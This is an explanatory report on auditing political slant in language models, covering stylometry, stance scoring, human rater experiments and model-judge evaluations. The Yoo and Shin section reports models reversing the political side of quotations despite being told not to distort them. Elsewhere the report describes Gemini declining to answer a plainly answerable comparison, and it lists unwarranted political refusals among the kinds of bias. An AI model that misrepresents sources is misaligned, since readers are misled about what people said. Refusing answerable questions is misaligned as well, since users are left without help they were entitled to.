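Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, tested whether a news article's style reveals its politics. They used 1,627 articles that nine publishers had posted during seven weekdays in September 2016. Three publishers were mainstream, and the other six were extremely one-sided, three on the left and three on the right. The classifier's features included function words, parts of speech, ten readability scores, paragraph length and the share of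 words in quotation marks. Each test used publishers absent from the training data, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising a publisher's house style.

The style classifier separated one-sided articles from mainstream ones with 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent for a classifier that used the articles' words. It found 89 per cent of the one-sided articles but also flagged 38 per cent of the mainstream ones. When it had to choose between left, right and mainstream, its accuracy fell to 60 per cent, below the word-based classifier's 64 per cent. Always answering "mainstream" would have been right 51 per cent of the time. Of the left-wing articles that the style classifier got wrong, it labelled 66 per cent as right-wing.

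Three-way choices are harder than two-way ones, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove that left and right write alike. More convincing evidence comes from a test in which Potthast and colleagues trained the classifier on only right-wing and mainstream articles. It still recognised 74 per cent of the left-wing articles as one-sided. In the reverse test it recognised 66 per cent of the right-wing articles. The classifier based on words recognised 68 and 48 per cent in the same two tests. One-sided articles on the left and right therefore share a style, at least among these six publishers.

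Some of the classifier's features may reflect more than style, because they include sequences of up to three characters, which can come from names or topic words. Potthast and colleagues limited this problem by dropping features that appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of the articles.

These results mean that stylometry can help auditors detect heated, partisan writing but is a poor way to find out which side a model's answers support. Auditors can also use it to check for unequal treatment. If a classifier using only style features can distinguish a model's answers supporting the tax from those opposing it, the model writes differently for the two sides.

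### Why tone is not position

Sentiment analysis scores how positive or negative a text's wording is. A simple version subtracts the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. This works fairly well for film reviews, where people who use warm words usually liked the film. In politics, people often support one thing by attacking another:

| | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
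| For a wealth tax | A wealth tax would give our schools a wonderful future. | It is shameful that billionaires still pay so little. |
| Against a wealth tax | Our generous investors deserve our thanks and a fair deal. | A wealth tax would be a disaster. |

An auditor who treated tone as position would get the upper right and lower left sentences wrong. The same problem occurs in real debates. When the US Senate considered Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court in 2018, opponents wrote angry posts about the sexual assault allegation against him and supporters about the delay it caused, so a post's anger gave almost no information about which side it was on.

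Even when tone and position usually match, using one for the other makes differences look smaller. Suppose that 80 per cent of one model's answers support the wealth tax, compared with 20 per cent of another's, and that tone matches position in 70 per cent of answers on each side. The share of positive answers would be:

First model: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent

Second model: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38 per cent

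The measured gap is 24 points, although the real gap is 60. If tone matched position only half the time, the measured gap would be zero. A more accurate sentiment classifier would not solve this, because the classifier in the example makes no mistakes about tone.

Some classifiers instead measure the tone towards a particular person or thing. This is an improvement, because "billionaires" and "wealth tax" can get different scores in the same sentence. *NewsMTSC*, a dataset by Felix Hamborg and Karsten Donnay, provides labelled examples from political news for training these classifiers. But the results then depend heavily on which targets are chosen and on the facts about them. Rozado found that chatbots wrote more positively about left-of-centre public figures than about right-of-centre ones. Part of such a gap could come from what the figures had done, since an accurate account of a criminal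 conviction will usually sound negative.

### An attempt to score content and style separately

The best-known attempt to separate content from style in language models is *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* by Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024). They asked 11 models to each write 1,000 news headlines on each of 14 topics. They measured the models' stance on ten of the topics, then looked at content and style.

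To measure stance, they first asked each model for headlines that openly took a side, such as "pro same-sex marriage" and "anti same-sex marriage". These served as anchors for the two ends of the scale. Another program turned every headline into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the similarity of two headlines could be calculated. For each ordinary headline, Bang and colleagues found the most similar anchor on each side and averaged the results:

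d(pro) = −average similarity to the nearest supporting anchor

d(opp) = −average similarity to the nearest opposing anchor

Strength of stance = |d(pro) − d(opp)|

If a model's headlines had an average similarity of 0.75 to the supporting anchors and 0.60 to the opposing ones, the model would count as a supporter with a strength of 0.15, the difference between the two. Bang and colleagues called a model neutral on a topic only if this difference was not statistically significant.

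The researchers measured content by using a language model to sort the headlines into 15 general frames, such as economics, morality and public safety, and another program to count the people, places and organisations named. They measured style by using a classifier trained on *NewsMTSC* to score the tone towards the most frequently mentioned names.

The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, are now outdated. They leaned liberal on gun control, same-sex marriage, public education and healthcare reform, but several opposed immigration or abortion rights. Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and topic counted as neutral. That count is a poor measure of how biased the models were, because with so many headlines even a small difference can be statistically significant. On reproductive rights, for example, ten of the 11 models had a stance, but the average strength was only about 3 per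 cent.

### Do the anchors measure only stance?

Using anchors from the model under test helps because the model's general writing habits should affect both the supporting and opposing headlines. But the model may also write differently for each side. If its ordinary headlines and supporting anchors are cheerful and its opposing anchors are angry, the ordinary headlines could be closer to the supporting anchors because of their tone.

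The instructions make the model more likely to misrepresent a side on some topics. On climate change, Bang and colleagues asked for "climate change advocate" and "climate change denier" headlines. "Denier" is a term of criticism, so a model might caricature sceptics, or write headlines about deniers instead of headlines a sceptic would write. On gun control, the two sides were "anti-gun" and "pro-gun", although many people who own and like guns support some controls.

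Separate anchors also make it hard to compare models. Support for same-sex marriage had a strength of 23 per cent in the larger Llama 2 model and 3.3 per cent in the smaller one. The larger model may have leaned further, or its two sets of anchors may have been further apart. An auditor could check by having each model write a second batch of openly supportive headlines and scoring them the same way. If the smaller model's openly supportive headlines scored only 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent would be a strong lean for that model.

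True statements can also affect the score. "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States" is accurate, but it resembles a headline a supporter would write. The larger Llama 2 model wrote about legalisation in 32 per cent of its headlines on same-sex marriage, and the smaller one in 15 per cent. Choosing that fact so often is a form of emphasis that may favour one side, but it is not the same as recommending a policy.

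### Is tone towards a name a measure of style?

A more basic problem with Bang and colleagues' style measure is that it can pick up political position as well as style. In three models that they examined closely, the tone was negative towards "same-sex marriage ban" and positive towards "same-sex couples". They rightly connect this to the models' support for same-sex marriage. But a negative attitude to a ban is already a position on the ban, so an auditor who counted it under both stance and style would report one opinion as two kinds of bias.

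An auditor can check whether a score measures style by trying to change it without changing the text's position. "The cruel ban must end" and "The ban should end" support the same policy, but the first is harsher, so the difference is one of style. The direction of the tone belongs with position, because no rewording can make a text favourable towards the ban while it still opposes it. An auditor could score the strength of the wording as style and record its direction under position.

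The content measure also overlaps with stance. Models that opposed the death penalty often mentioned Pope Francis, as in headlines about his calls to abolish it. Mentioning him is a choice about whose views to report, but these headlines also contain an argument for abolition.

Bang and colleagues' additional test of wording comes closer to measuring style. They used a classifier trained to detect biased word choice, which flagged between 0.5 and 18.8 per cent of the headlines from one model, Jais, depending on the topic. Their counts of frames and names also help compare emphasis. On same-sex marriage, the smaller Llama 2 model mentioned the Supreme Court almost twice as often as the average model. Measuring tone towards political targets does not separate content from style, though the aim is sound. The audit of Pakistani languages mentioned earlier also treated positive and negative wording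 as style, so the same caution applies.

### Slanted wording and slanted facts

A text can favour one side without any loaded words. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) calls this informational bias. It comes from including a side issue, a speculation or a piece of background that affects how readers feel about someone. The paper distinguishes it from lexical bias, which comes from wording. An editor can usually remove lexical bias by replacing a few words. For example, "The senator admitted that the tax would cost money" becomes fairer when "said" replaces "admitted".

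In one example, a Fox News article about Democrats who demanded the release of Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election added that several of them had used petitions on the subject to collect supporters' email addresses. This detail would be harmless in an article about campaign methods, but here it suggests that the demand was self-serving.

Fan and colleagues collected 300 articles about 100 events, with one article per event from each of Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. Annotators marked 1,727 biased passages, of which 72 per cent were informational and 28 per cent lexical. Almost half of the informational bias was inside quotations, so a journalist could include a hostile opinion without expressing it directly.

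These judgements were difficult. Before discussion, two annotators' markings overlapped with an F1 of only 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias. Annotators sometimes marked a policy as negative simply because they disagreed with it. To decide whether a detail was relevant, they checked whether the other articles on the same event included it. This method is sensible, but it would miss an important fact that all three outlets left out.

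Automatic methods were poor at detecting bias. Two standard word lists each found less than 1 per cent of the lexically biased words, even in sentences known to contain some. A classifier trained to find sentences with informational bias reached an F1 of 0.43. It processed each sentence separately, so it could not detect whether a detail was out of place in the article. Newer models can process whole articles, but they would still need other accounts of the event to detect what an article left out.

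Auditors of chatbots can use the same comparison. They could list the main facts and arguments about the wealth tax, mark the side that each one helps, and count the words a model gives to each side:

Emphasis = (words for − words against) ÷ (words for + words against)

An answer with 45 words on the revenue from the tax and 9 words on rich people moving abroad would score (45 − 9) ÷ 54 = 0.67. A score of zero is not necessarily fair either, since one side may have better evidence, so the measure is most useful for comparing answers to the same question.

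### Quotations that change sides

Word counts are even less useful when a model changes what someone said. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) asked seven models to write news articles from sets of ten invented interview statements on political topics. The sets varied in their share of left-wing and right-wing statements. The instructions required at least one quotation and prohibited distorting its meaning.

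Depending on the model, 33 to 38 per cent of the quotations in the resulting 10,850 articles expressed the opposite side from the original statement. A supporter of stricter immigration rules, for instance, might appear as an opponent. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 67 per cent of these reversals turned a right-wing speaker into a left-wing one. With GPT-4o the share was 52 per cent, which is almost even. An even split would keep the average slant near zero but still misrepresent the speakers.

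Vague statements do not seem to explain the reversals. Yoo and Shin wrote each opinion in an explicit and an implicit version, and every model produced more reversals with the explicit ones.

The rate is surprisingly high, but there are reasons to treat it with caution. The instructions described the models as journalists with no duty to be neutral, which may have made distortion more likely. GPT-4o also did the labelling. Two people agreed with it almost perfectly on 150 articles, but those articles were all about immigration and came from a single model. The tested models are also old. The study still shows why an auditor should compare quotations with their sources, since a reversed quotation can be calm, grammatical and free of partisan phrases.

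### ChatGPT's answers with memory on and off

Emphasis may also be the main source of slant in a recent audit of ordinary ChatGPT accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, reports preliminary results from 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, a browser extension used each user's account to send ChatGPT questions about candidates' positions, the Trump administration, voting advice and local election news.

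ChatGPT can use information from earlier conversations to personalise its answers. To measure the effect, the researchers sent each question four times, twice with this memory on and twice with it off. Two language models rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers were personalised.

Repeating the question in each setting was important because ChatGPT's answers vary anyway. Suppose the answers with memory score −1 and −1, and those without memory score 0 and −1. Comparing only the first answer from each pair would suggest that memory moved the slant by a full point. The researchers instead calculated:

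Memory effect = average gap between settings − average gap within a setting

An answer with memory can be paired with one without in four ways, and the gaps are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The gaps within the two settings are 0 and 1, which also average 0.5, so the memory effect is zero.

In the real data, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers also moved by 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. These shifts are small, but some individual answers changed much more. When a Democrat in Michigan asked whom to vote for to protect democracy, the answer without memory was rated 0, while the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Such direct advice appeared in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

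The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources that ChatGPT cited. They conclude that the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on ruling out other explanations and on model judges that may be biased. A more direct test would be to list the facts and arguments in each answer and check which ones appear only when memory is on.

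Such a list could also help explain why the answers move towards the user's party. If ChatGPT's memory includes the fact that someone runs a small business, its answers may say more about business taxes and less about healthcare. Those answers would be more relevant to the user, and they could favour the Republican candidate without partisan phrasing or a change in tone.

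## What human raters respond to when they judge political lean

Auditors can ask people which way a text leans instead of counting its words or facts. Each reader gives a single answer based on the text's recommendation, vocabulary and choice of facts. These ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because they don't show which of the three the reader reacted to. Experiments on political speech help separate them, because researchers can change a few words in a politician's statement and see whether readers' guesses about policy also change.

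### Guessing a policy from a phrase

Neuner (2025), in *Can (Thin) Populism be Manipulated without Manipulating Host Ideology?*, ran such an experiment with 1,403 Americans in May 2024 and 690 people in the UK in March 2025. Each participant read six pairs of short statements by invented politicians. Each statement combined three parts at random:

| Part | Versions |
|---|---|
| People-centrism | Nothing, or "I will always defend the will of the people!", or the same sentence with "the American people" or "honest, hardworking citizens" |
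| Anti-elitism | Nothing, or "In contrast to the corrupt elite, my priorities are not self-serving", or the same sentence with "out-of-touch bureaucrats" or "Washington insiders" |
| Filler | One of four vague statements, such as a promise to put children first |

The British version used "the British people" and "Westminster insiders". After each pair, participants chose which politician was more likely to say that politicians should always listen to the people, and which was more likely to say that many in the political class are crooked. They also chose which was more likely to want less immigration and which was more likely to be conservative. None of the statements mentioned immigration.

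This is a conjoint experiment. The parts of each statement vary independently, so researchers can estimate the effect of one phrase by averaging over everything else. If no phrase made a difference, participants would choose the politician who used a given phrase about 50 per cent of the time.

The phrases did change how populist the politicians seemed. All three people-centred phrases had similar effects on perceived people-centrism. When a politician attacked "the corrupt elite", participants picked that politician as the more likely critic of the political class 64 per cent of the time. "Out-of-touch bureaucrats" had a weaker effect, and "Washington insiders" weaker still.

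Some phrases also changed the position that participants inferred:

| Phrase | Inferred position, United States | Inferred position, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| "The people" | No change | No change |
| "The American people" or "the British people" | More conservative, for less immigration | The same, with a larger effect |
| "Honest, hardworking citizens" | More conservative, for less immigration | No such pattern |
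| "The corrupt elite" | No different from the other anti-elite phrases | For less immigration |

People-centrism by itself did not suggest a policy, but naming the nation did. Neuner recommends that researchers use "the people" instead of "the American people" in experiments on populism.

The effects were small, with estimates for both conservatism and immigration between roughly 45 and 55 per cent. The American effects also did not appear when participants rated each politician on a five-point scale instead of choosing between two. The headline of Dolan's news report, *Populist appeals often signal ideology, even when no policies are mentioned* (2025), therefore overstates the results. However, Neuner designed the study to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference, so it could have missed a smaller effect of "the people".

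Half of the American participants also saw whether each politician was a Democrat or a Republican. Among them, "the American people" had less effect on how conservative a politician seemed, though politicians who used the phrase still seemed more conservative than those who said "the people". Only one of four overall tests found that party information changed the effects of the phrases, so the evidence that this information stops readers from guessing is weak.

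Even the filler statements affected how conservative and people-centred the politicians seemed. Neuner had chosen them because they were vague and did not expect this effect. An auditor who writes a "neutral" passage for comparison should therefore test how people read it, since readers may find a political signal in a sentence about children or semiconductor factories.

The report's opening passage against the wealth tax begins "Ordinary families built this country with their own hands", which resembles "honest, hardworking citizens". The passage for the tax begins with "Working people". American raters might judge both as slightly more conservative than the plain versions. But Neuner asked only about immigration and general conservatism, so the experiment doesn't show whether such phrases affect perceived positions on tax. A direct recommendation to Congress would probably affect raters'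 judgments much more.

The wording of the question matters too. Neuner did not ask participants how populist the politicians were, because the public often confuses populism with nativism, the view that a country belongs to its native-born people. An auditor who asked raters "Is this answer populist?" might partly measure how hostile to immigrants the answer seemed.

### Anti-elite language as a dog whistle

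Bonikowski and Zhang (2023), in *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics*, offer an explanation for why readers connect populist language with immigration. A political dog whistle is a phrase that sounds harmless but prompts hostility towards a group, especially in listeners who share the speaker's outlook. Bonikowski and Zhang tested whether attacks on politicians work this way in the United States.

Participants read one of three passages, each 107 words long. One described in neutral terms why governments find it hard to stay in touch with voters. Another accused politicians of serving themselves and their rich friends, and the third attacked illegal immigrants. Participants then rated their feelings towards various groups. The passage about politicians did not mention ethnic minorities, but people who read it rated minority groups lower than people who read the neutral passage did. This happened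 only among Republicans and Trump supporters.

A second experiment used complaints more common on the left. One passage attacked Wall Street and billionaires, and another blamed China for taking American jobs. The China passage made moderate and conservative Democrats feel more negative towards China, but the billionaire passage did not. If us-versus-them language generally made people hostile to outsiders, the billionaire passage should have had some effect too. Bonikowski and Zhang conclude that the link on the right comes from politicians who regularly combine attacks on elites with attacks on minorities. Left-wing politicians had not combined attacks on billionaires with attacks on China in the same way.

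Bonikowski and Zhang's earlier draft described a wider effect than the published paper. Among all 935 participants in the first experiment, average warmth towards African Americans was 75.4 out of 100 after the neutral passage and 69.8 after the populist one. About half the participants were Republicans, so a drop among Republicans alone could have lowered the overall average. The published finding is the better one to rely on.

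In a separate test described in the draft, people guessed who had given the populist speech. They named both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, which makes sense because the passage combined lines from left-wing and right-wing speeches. Readers as a group can therefore find a text politically ambiguous even when it affects Republicans and Democrats differently.

These experiments measured readers' own feelings, not the positions they attributed to the speaker. A reader might feel colder towards immigrants after reading the passage without believing that the speaker wanted fewer of them. The populist passage also included the phrase "hard-working American taxpayers", which is close to the two phrases that had the clearest effects in Neuner's American sample. The reaction may have come partly from that phrase rather than from the attack on politicians.

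Because Republicans and Democrats react differently, the choice of raters can affect an audit's result. A panel with more Republicans might react more strongly to the same populist answer, so the auditor should report each party's ratings as well as the average.

### Perceiving a position and preferring a candidate

In many experiments on populist language, researchers ask people which candidate they would vote for. This doesn't measure which policies people think the candidate supports. For example, someone might correctly recognise that two candidates both favour a wealth tax and still prefer the one who speaks calmly.

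The Loop's *Don't exaggerate the importance of populism* summarises three experiments that varied populist appeals and policies separately. In all three, policies affected votes more than the appeals did. In one, Neuner and Wratil asked a representative sample of Germans to choose between pairs of invented candidates. Some populist appeals, such as a promise to defend citizens' interests, increased support, but a call to overthrow the political elite reduced it, according to a summary from the American Political Science Association.

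Castanho Silva, Neuner and Wratil (2023), in *Populism and candidate support in the US*, repeated the experiment with Americans. Strong policy positions again mattered more than populist appeals, and the appeals worked about equally well on voters with and without populist attitudes. Unlike in the German experiment, anti-elite appeals did better than people-centred ones.

In a 2024 experiment, Dai and Kustov asked Americans to choose between primary candidates from their preferred party. *What is populism actually good for* (2026), a first-person account of what appears to be the same experiment, reports that no populist feature affected people's choices, alone or in combination, but that policies matching their own preferences had a large effect.

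In the experiments, when voters know a candidate's policies, those policies influence their choice more than populist language does. This result is too limited to show that voters can separate style from position. The experiments are also a poor test of what readers infer when a text leaves its position unclear, because stated policies leave less to guess.

A phrase can also have no average effect on support because the inferences voters draw from it push them in opposite directions. Suppose the phrase "the American people" makes all voters think a candidate is more conservative, and support rises by 10 percentage points among conservatives and falls by 10 among liberals. If the two groups are equally large, the average effect on support is zero, even though every voter has changed their mind about the candidate's position.

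Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit style with an effect that came from an inferred position. If a candidate gains votes by mentioning "the American people", the gain might come from voters who assume that the candidate will reduce immigration. Neuner tested the phrases because of this possibility.

Kollberg, Lauderdale and Wratil (2025) came closer to separating style from position in an experiment with about 9,000 people in the UK. Participants read an argument from an invented candidate whose positions they did not know. The argument was for or against a proposal on one of nine issues, and it used either populist or non-populist language. This gave 36 combinations, with each position appearing in both styles.

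Kollberg and colleagues measured how participants rated the candidate and whether their own views on the issue changed. These measures are useful for studying persuasion, but they don't show which other positions participants thought the candidate held. Some of the populist wording, such as "globalist elites", may also have suggested positions. Neuner says this phrase refers more openly to a host ideology than general terms such as "political elite" do. An auditor could reuse the design with less loaded wording and ask participants what they think the candidate wants.

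### Party labels and trained coders

Trained coders with written rules might be less easily swayed than ordinary voters, who have no instructions for reading a political statement. *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017) tested this with ten coders. Each coder decided whether 200 statements from election manifestos were for or against immigration. The researchers gave the statements random party labels and left some unlabeled.

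Coders were more likely to call a statement pro-immigration if its party label named the Greens. Labels naming mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect. A populist radical right label made coders less likely to choose the anti-immigration category. This is surprising, because coders who expect a party to oppose immigration might be expected to read its statements that way. One possible explanation is that coders expect very harsh language from the radical right, so an ordinary call for stricter rules may seem mild by comparison.

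Two of the ten coders did not fit an assumption in Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's statistical model, but relaxing it for those two did not change the estimated effects of the labels. The experiment is good evidence that party labels can influence trained readers. Because it used only ten coders and covered only one issue, it is weaker evidence about how large the influence would be elsewhere.

Auditors should remove party names before raters see a text, as long as this doesn't change its meaning. In an audit of chatbots, they should also hide the name of the model and its developer, because a rater who knows that an answer came from Elon Musk's company may expect it to lean right. Party labels also matter for automatic coding, and *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) tests whether they influence language models.

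### When it is reasonable to infer a position from style

It may be reasonable for readers to guess a politician's position from style, because the two often go together in real politics. Suppose half of all politicians want less immigration. Of those, 60 per cent say "the American people" in their speeches, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Among politicians who use the phrase, the share who want less immigration is:

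(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60 per cent

A reader who hears the phrase and raises their estimate from 50 to 60 per cent has used the evidence correctly. The small effects in Neuner's experiment would fit a weak clue like this. The differences between the United States and the UK would fit too, since readers in each country hear different combinations of style and policy.

There is evidence that rhetorical style and political position are in fact associated. In *Speaking populism*, the experiment with people who had taken the *Guardian* quiz, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that populist language goes with some issues more than others. In Bonikowski and Gidron's campaign speeches, Democrats mostly attacked economic elites, while most Republicans attacked politicians and bureaucrats.

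But readers do not seem to use all the available clues. Neuner found that American readers judged a politician who attacks "out-of-touch bureaucrats" to be no more conservative than one who attacks "the corrupt elite". They should have seen a difference if they had learned from the pattern in the campaign speeches that Bonikowski and Gidron studied. Readers may have made the inference too weakly for the experiment to detect, or political language may have changed since those campaigns.

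A guess that is reasonable for politicians may be wrong for a chatbot. If a model says "the American people" equally often in answers for and against immigration, the phrase contains no information about its position. Replacing both 60 and 40 per cent in the calculation with 50 per cent gives 50 per cent, the reader's starting estimate. Part of an audit's job is to find out whether style and position go together in a model's writing, so the auditor can't assume that they do when interpreting the ratings.

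Style is also poor evidence about a position the text already states. If a passage ends with "Congress should pass the wealth tax", a rater does not need to guess its position on the tax from a phrase like "the people". The rater might still use the style to guess the model's views on immigration, but the auditor should record that guess separately.

Trained coders can make the results circular when they use background knowledge. Suppose a coder marks an unclear manifesto sentence as pro-immigration because it came from the Greens. A researcher then uses the coded sentences to measure the Greens' position on immigration and finds that the party supports it. Part of that result comes from what the coder already believed about the party rather than from the manifesto.

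### How Americans rated 24 chatbots

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used public perceptions to measure slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that they collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 Americans, who compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics without knowing which model had written each answer.

Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning Democratic. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, raters saw the answers of nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

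In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with models released by the late summer of 2025. Gemini was again the exception among the major models, but this time Grok had the strongest perceived left-wing slant. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, although Democrats also saw it in three of the five models compared. These rankings are now out of date, and they can shift quickly, as they did between the two rounds.

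Democrats and Republicans both saw a left-wing slant, which is good evidence that the ratings reflect something in the answers. If the ratings had come only from partisan suspicion, Democrats would probably have seen a right-wing slant. But the agreement does not show what raters noticed. A recommendation, a friendly description of one side or a missing argument could each make an answer seem left-leaning to both groups.

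The study's experiment with the models' instructions comes closest to testing this. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less left-wing slant in the answers. The change was strongest among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. The new answers contained more ambivalent words, which the researchers think may explain the improvement.

That explanation is plausible, but the instruction could have changed much more than a few words. Suppose a chatbot writes "Congress should pass the wealth tax." After an instruction to be neutral, it might write "The tax could raise revenue, but critics worry that investment would fall." The second version is more hesitant, includes an argument from the other side and no longer makes a recommendation. If people rate it as less slanted, they could be responding to the style, the emphasis or the position.

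A test of ambivalent wording alone would have to keep the recommendation, as in "On balance, Congress should probably pass the wealth tax, though reasonable people disagree." If this sentence improved ratings as much as the fully neutral answer, hedging would be enough to make an answer seem less biased. The existing comparison cannot show whether it would.

### The case for measuring perceived slant

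Hall argues that perceived slant is the right thing to measure because contested political questions have no correct answer to judge a model by. For example, participants rated Alibaba's Qwen as left-leaning, Gemini as neutral and Amazon's Nova as right-leaning for their answers on whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. All three answers could be factually accurate and still reflect different values. Public ratings let an auditor compare them without first deciding which view is right.

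Perceptions also affect whether people trust a chatbot. Showing that a model supports left-wing and right-wing policies equally often would not build much trust if half the public still saw its answers as biased. Hall also thinks public judgments are more legitimate than companies' tests of their own models, because companies should not grade their own work.

This is a strong reason to ask the public, but a weaker reason to treat the average rating as the only target. Hall acknowledges that neutrality and truth can conflict. When asked in February 2024 whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, Gemini declined to choose, which avoided taking sides but was plainly inadequate. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose questions that depend mainly on values, which reduces this problem for their study but limits what the results can show about factual disputes.

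Perceived slant also shifts with public opinion, even if a model's answers stay the same. That is reasonable for a measure of public trust, but confusing for a developer trying to tell whether the latest version is more partisan.

The most important objection is that a slant rating cannot tell a developer what to fix. Three answers about the wealth tax could all get the same left-leaning score for different reasons:

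| Answer | Likely source of the perceived slant | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Calmly recommends the tax | Position | Remove the recommendation |
| Makes no recommendation but complains about a "rigged system" | Style and framing | Reword the complaint |
| Gives 45 words to the revenue and 9 to the costs | Emphasis | Cover the costs more fully |

A developer who knew only the score might train the first model to use more hesitant language. The score could then improve even though the model still made the same recommendation.

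Despite the objection, auditors can use the ratings to find answers that need closer inspection and to detect a slant that word lists and position scores miss. But to explain the slant, they need more information from the raters.

### Asking raters for their reasons

Stray and colleagues compared ordinary chatbot answers with balanced and one-sided ones, and asked participants to write why they liked or disliked an answer. They used a language model and manual coding to find 25 common reasons for liking an answer and 22 for disliking one. They then used another model to count how often each reason appeared.

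They did this only for strong reactions, which they defined as average approval scores of at least 0.75 or at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Type of answer | Strong approval | Strong disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 7% |
| One-sided | 34% | 14% |
| Balanced | 42% | 4% |

One-sided answers drew strong disapproval more than three times as often as balanced ones, but about a third of people strongly approved of them. Approval is therefore a poor substitute for asking raters about lean, because someone may enjoy an answer that they know is biased towards their own side.

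Hall found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher average quality scores to chatbot answers rated as unslanted than to answers that favoured either party. People may value neutrality, or they may be more willing to call an answer neutral when they like it. The close link between approval and perceived bias in Stray and colleagues' ratings fits either explanation.

Raters' written comments could help an auditor tell whether they were responding to position or style. The auditor could separate comments about position, such as "wants higher taxes", from comments about style, such as "sounds angry". But raters don't always know what influenced them. A rater who inferred a conservative position from the phrase "the American people" might say that the answer opposed immigration, without realising that it never mentioned the subject.

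More specific questions would reduce this problem. An auditor could ask "Does this answer support passing the wealth tax, rejecting it, or neither?" and have raters mark the words that support their choice. A separate question could ask how angry or calm the answer sounds. If a rater says an answer opposes the tax but can mark only "ordinary families" as evidence, the rater probably inferred the position from the style.

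## Classifiers and language models as judges of political lean

Having people rate the position and tone of thousands of answers separately is slow and expensive, so most audits now use a model judge, a language model that scores or labels a model's output. The auditor still has to decide what to ask, because a single bias rating is as hard to interpret from a model judge as from a person.

### From a rubric to a score

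The auditor writes a rubric that defines what counts as bias and how to score it. The judge reads the rubric, a user's request and the chatbot's answer, then returns a score. The auditor combines the scores from all requests, usually by averaging them.

A rubric can include the same separate questions about position and tone, so that the judge scores each one. If the rubric calls for a single bias score instead, the judge determines how much position and tone each count toward it.

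The same judgements can also produce different scores, depending on how the auditor converts them. Some judges write a number, but auditors can instead read the probability that a judge assigns to a label. Suppose a judge assigns the label "even-handed" to three pairs of answers with probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.55. If the auditor passes every pair above 0.5, the chatbot scores 100 per cent. If the threshold is 0.6, it scores 67 per cent.

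### Five kinds of bias in one score

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions for its 2025 evaluation, five on each of 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question refers to an invasion and asks why the military isn't protecting the border.

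The judge was GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. It looked for five kinds of bias in each answer:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the slant of the question
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own
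- **Asymmetric coverage:** stressing one side where several views are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one
- **Political refusals:** declining to answer without a good reason

The judge scored each kind of bias and then gave a final score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI checked the judge against reference answers written as examples of objectivity, and even those did not score zero. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Charged questions produced the most bias, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones.

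When OpenAI applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT use, it estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of answers showed signs of political bias. The rate is low partly because few people ask slanted political questions. If 1 per cent of all answers were about politics, 0.01 per cent of the total would be 1 per cent of the political answers.

The rubric allows a model to mirror a user's tone but not to amplify the user's politics, a distinction that is difficult to judge. Suppose an angry user asks why billionaires get away with paying so little, and the chatbot replies, "It is infuriating when the rules seem to favour the rich." A judge could reasonably decide that the chatbot is sympathizing with the user's anger or that it is escalating the user's politics.

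### Matched requests from opposing sides

Anthropic's evaluation compares a model's answers to paired requests from opposite political sides. It has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for persuasive essays and funny stories, questions about evidence, and questions about what the model would support.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each pair of answers was even-handed, whether the answers acknowledged opposing perspectives, and whether the model refused. A pair is even-handed if both answers are helpful and offer similar depth and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

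Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The Claude, Grok and Llama models ran with their companies' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, but GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic found that these instructions can noticeably affect the results.

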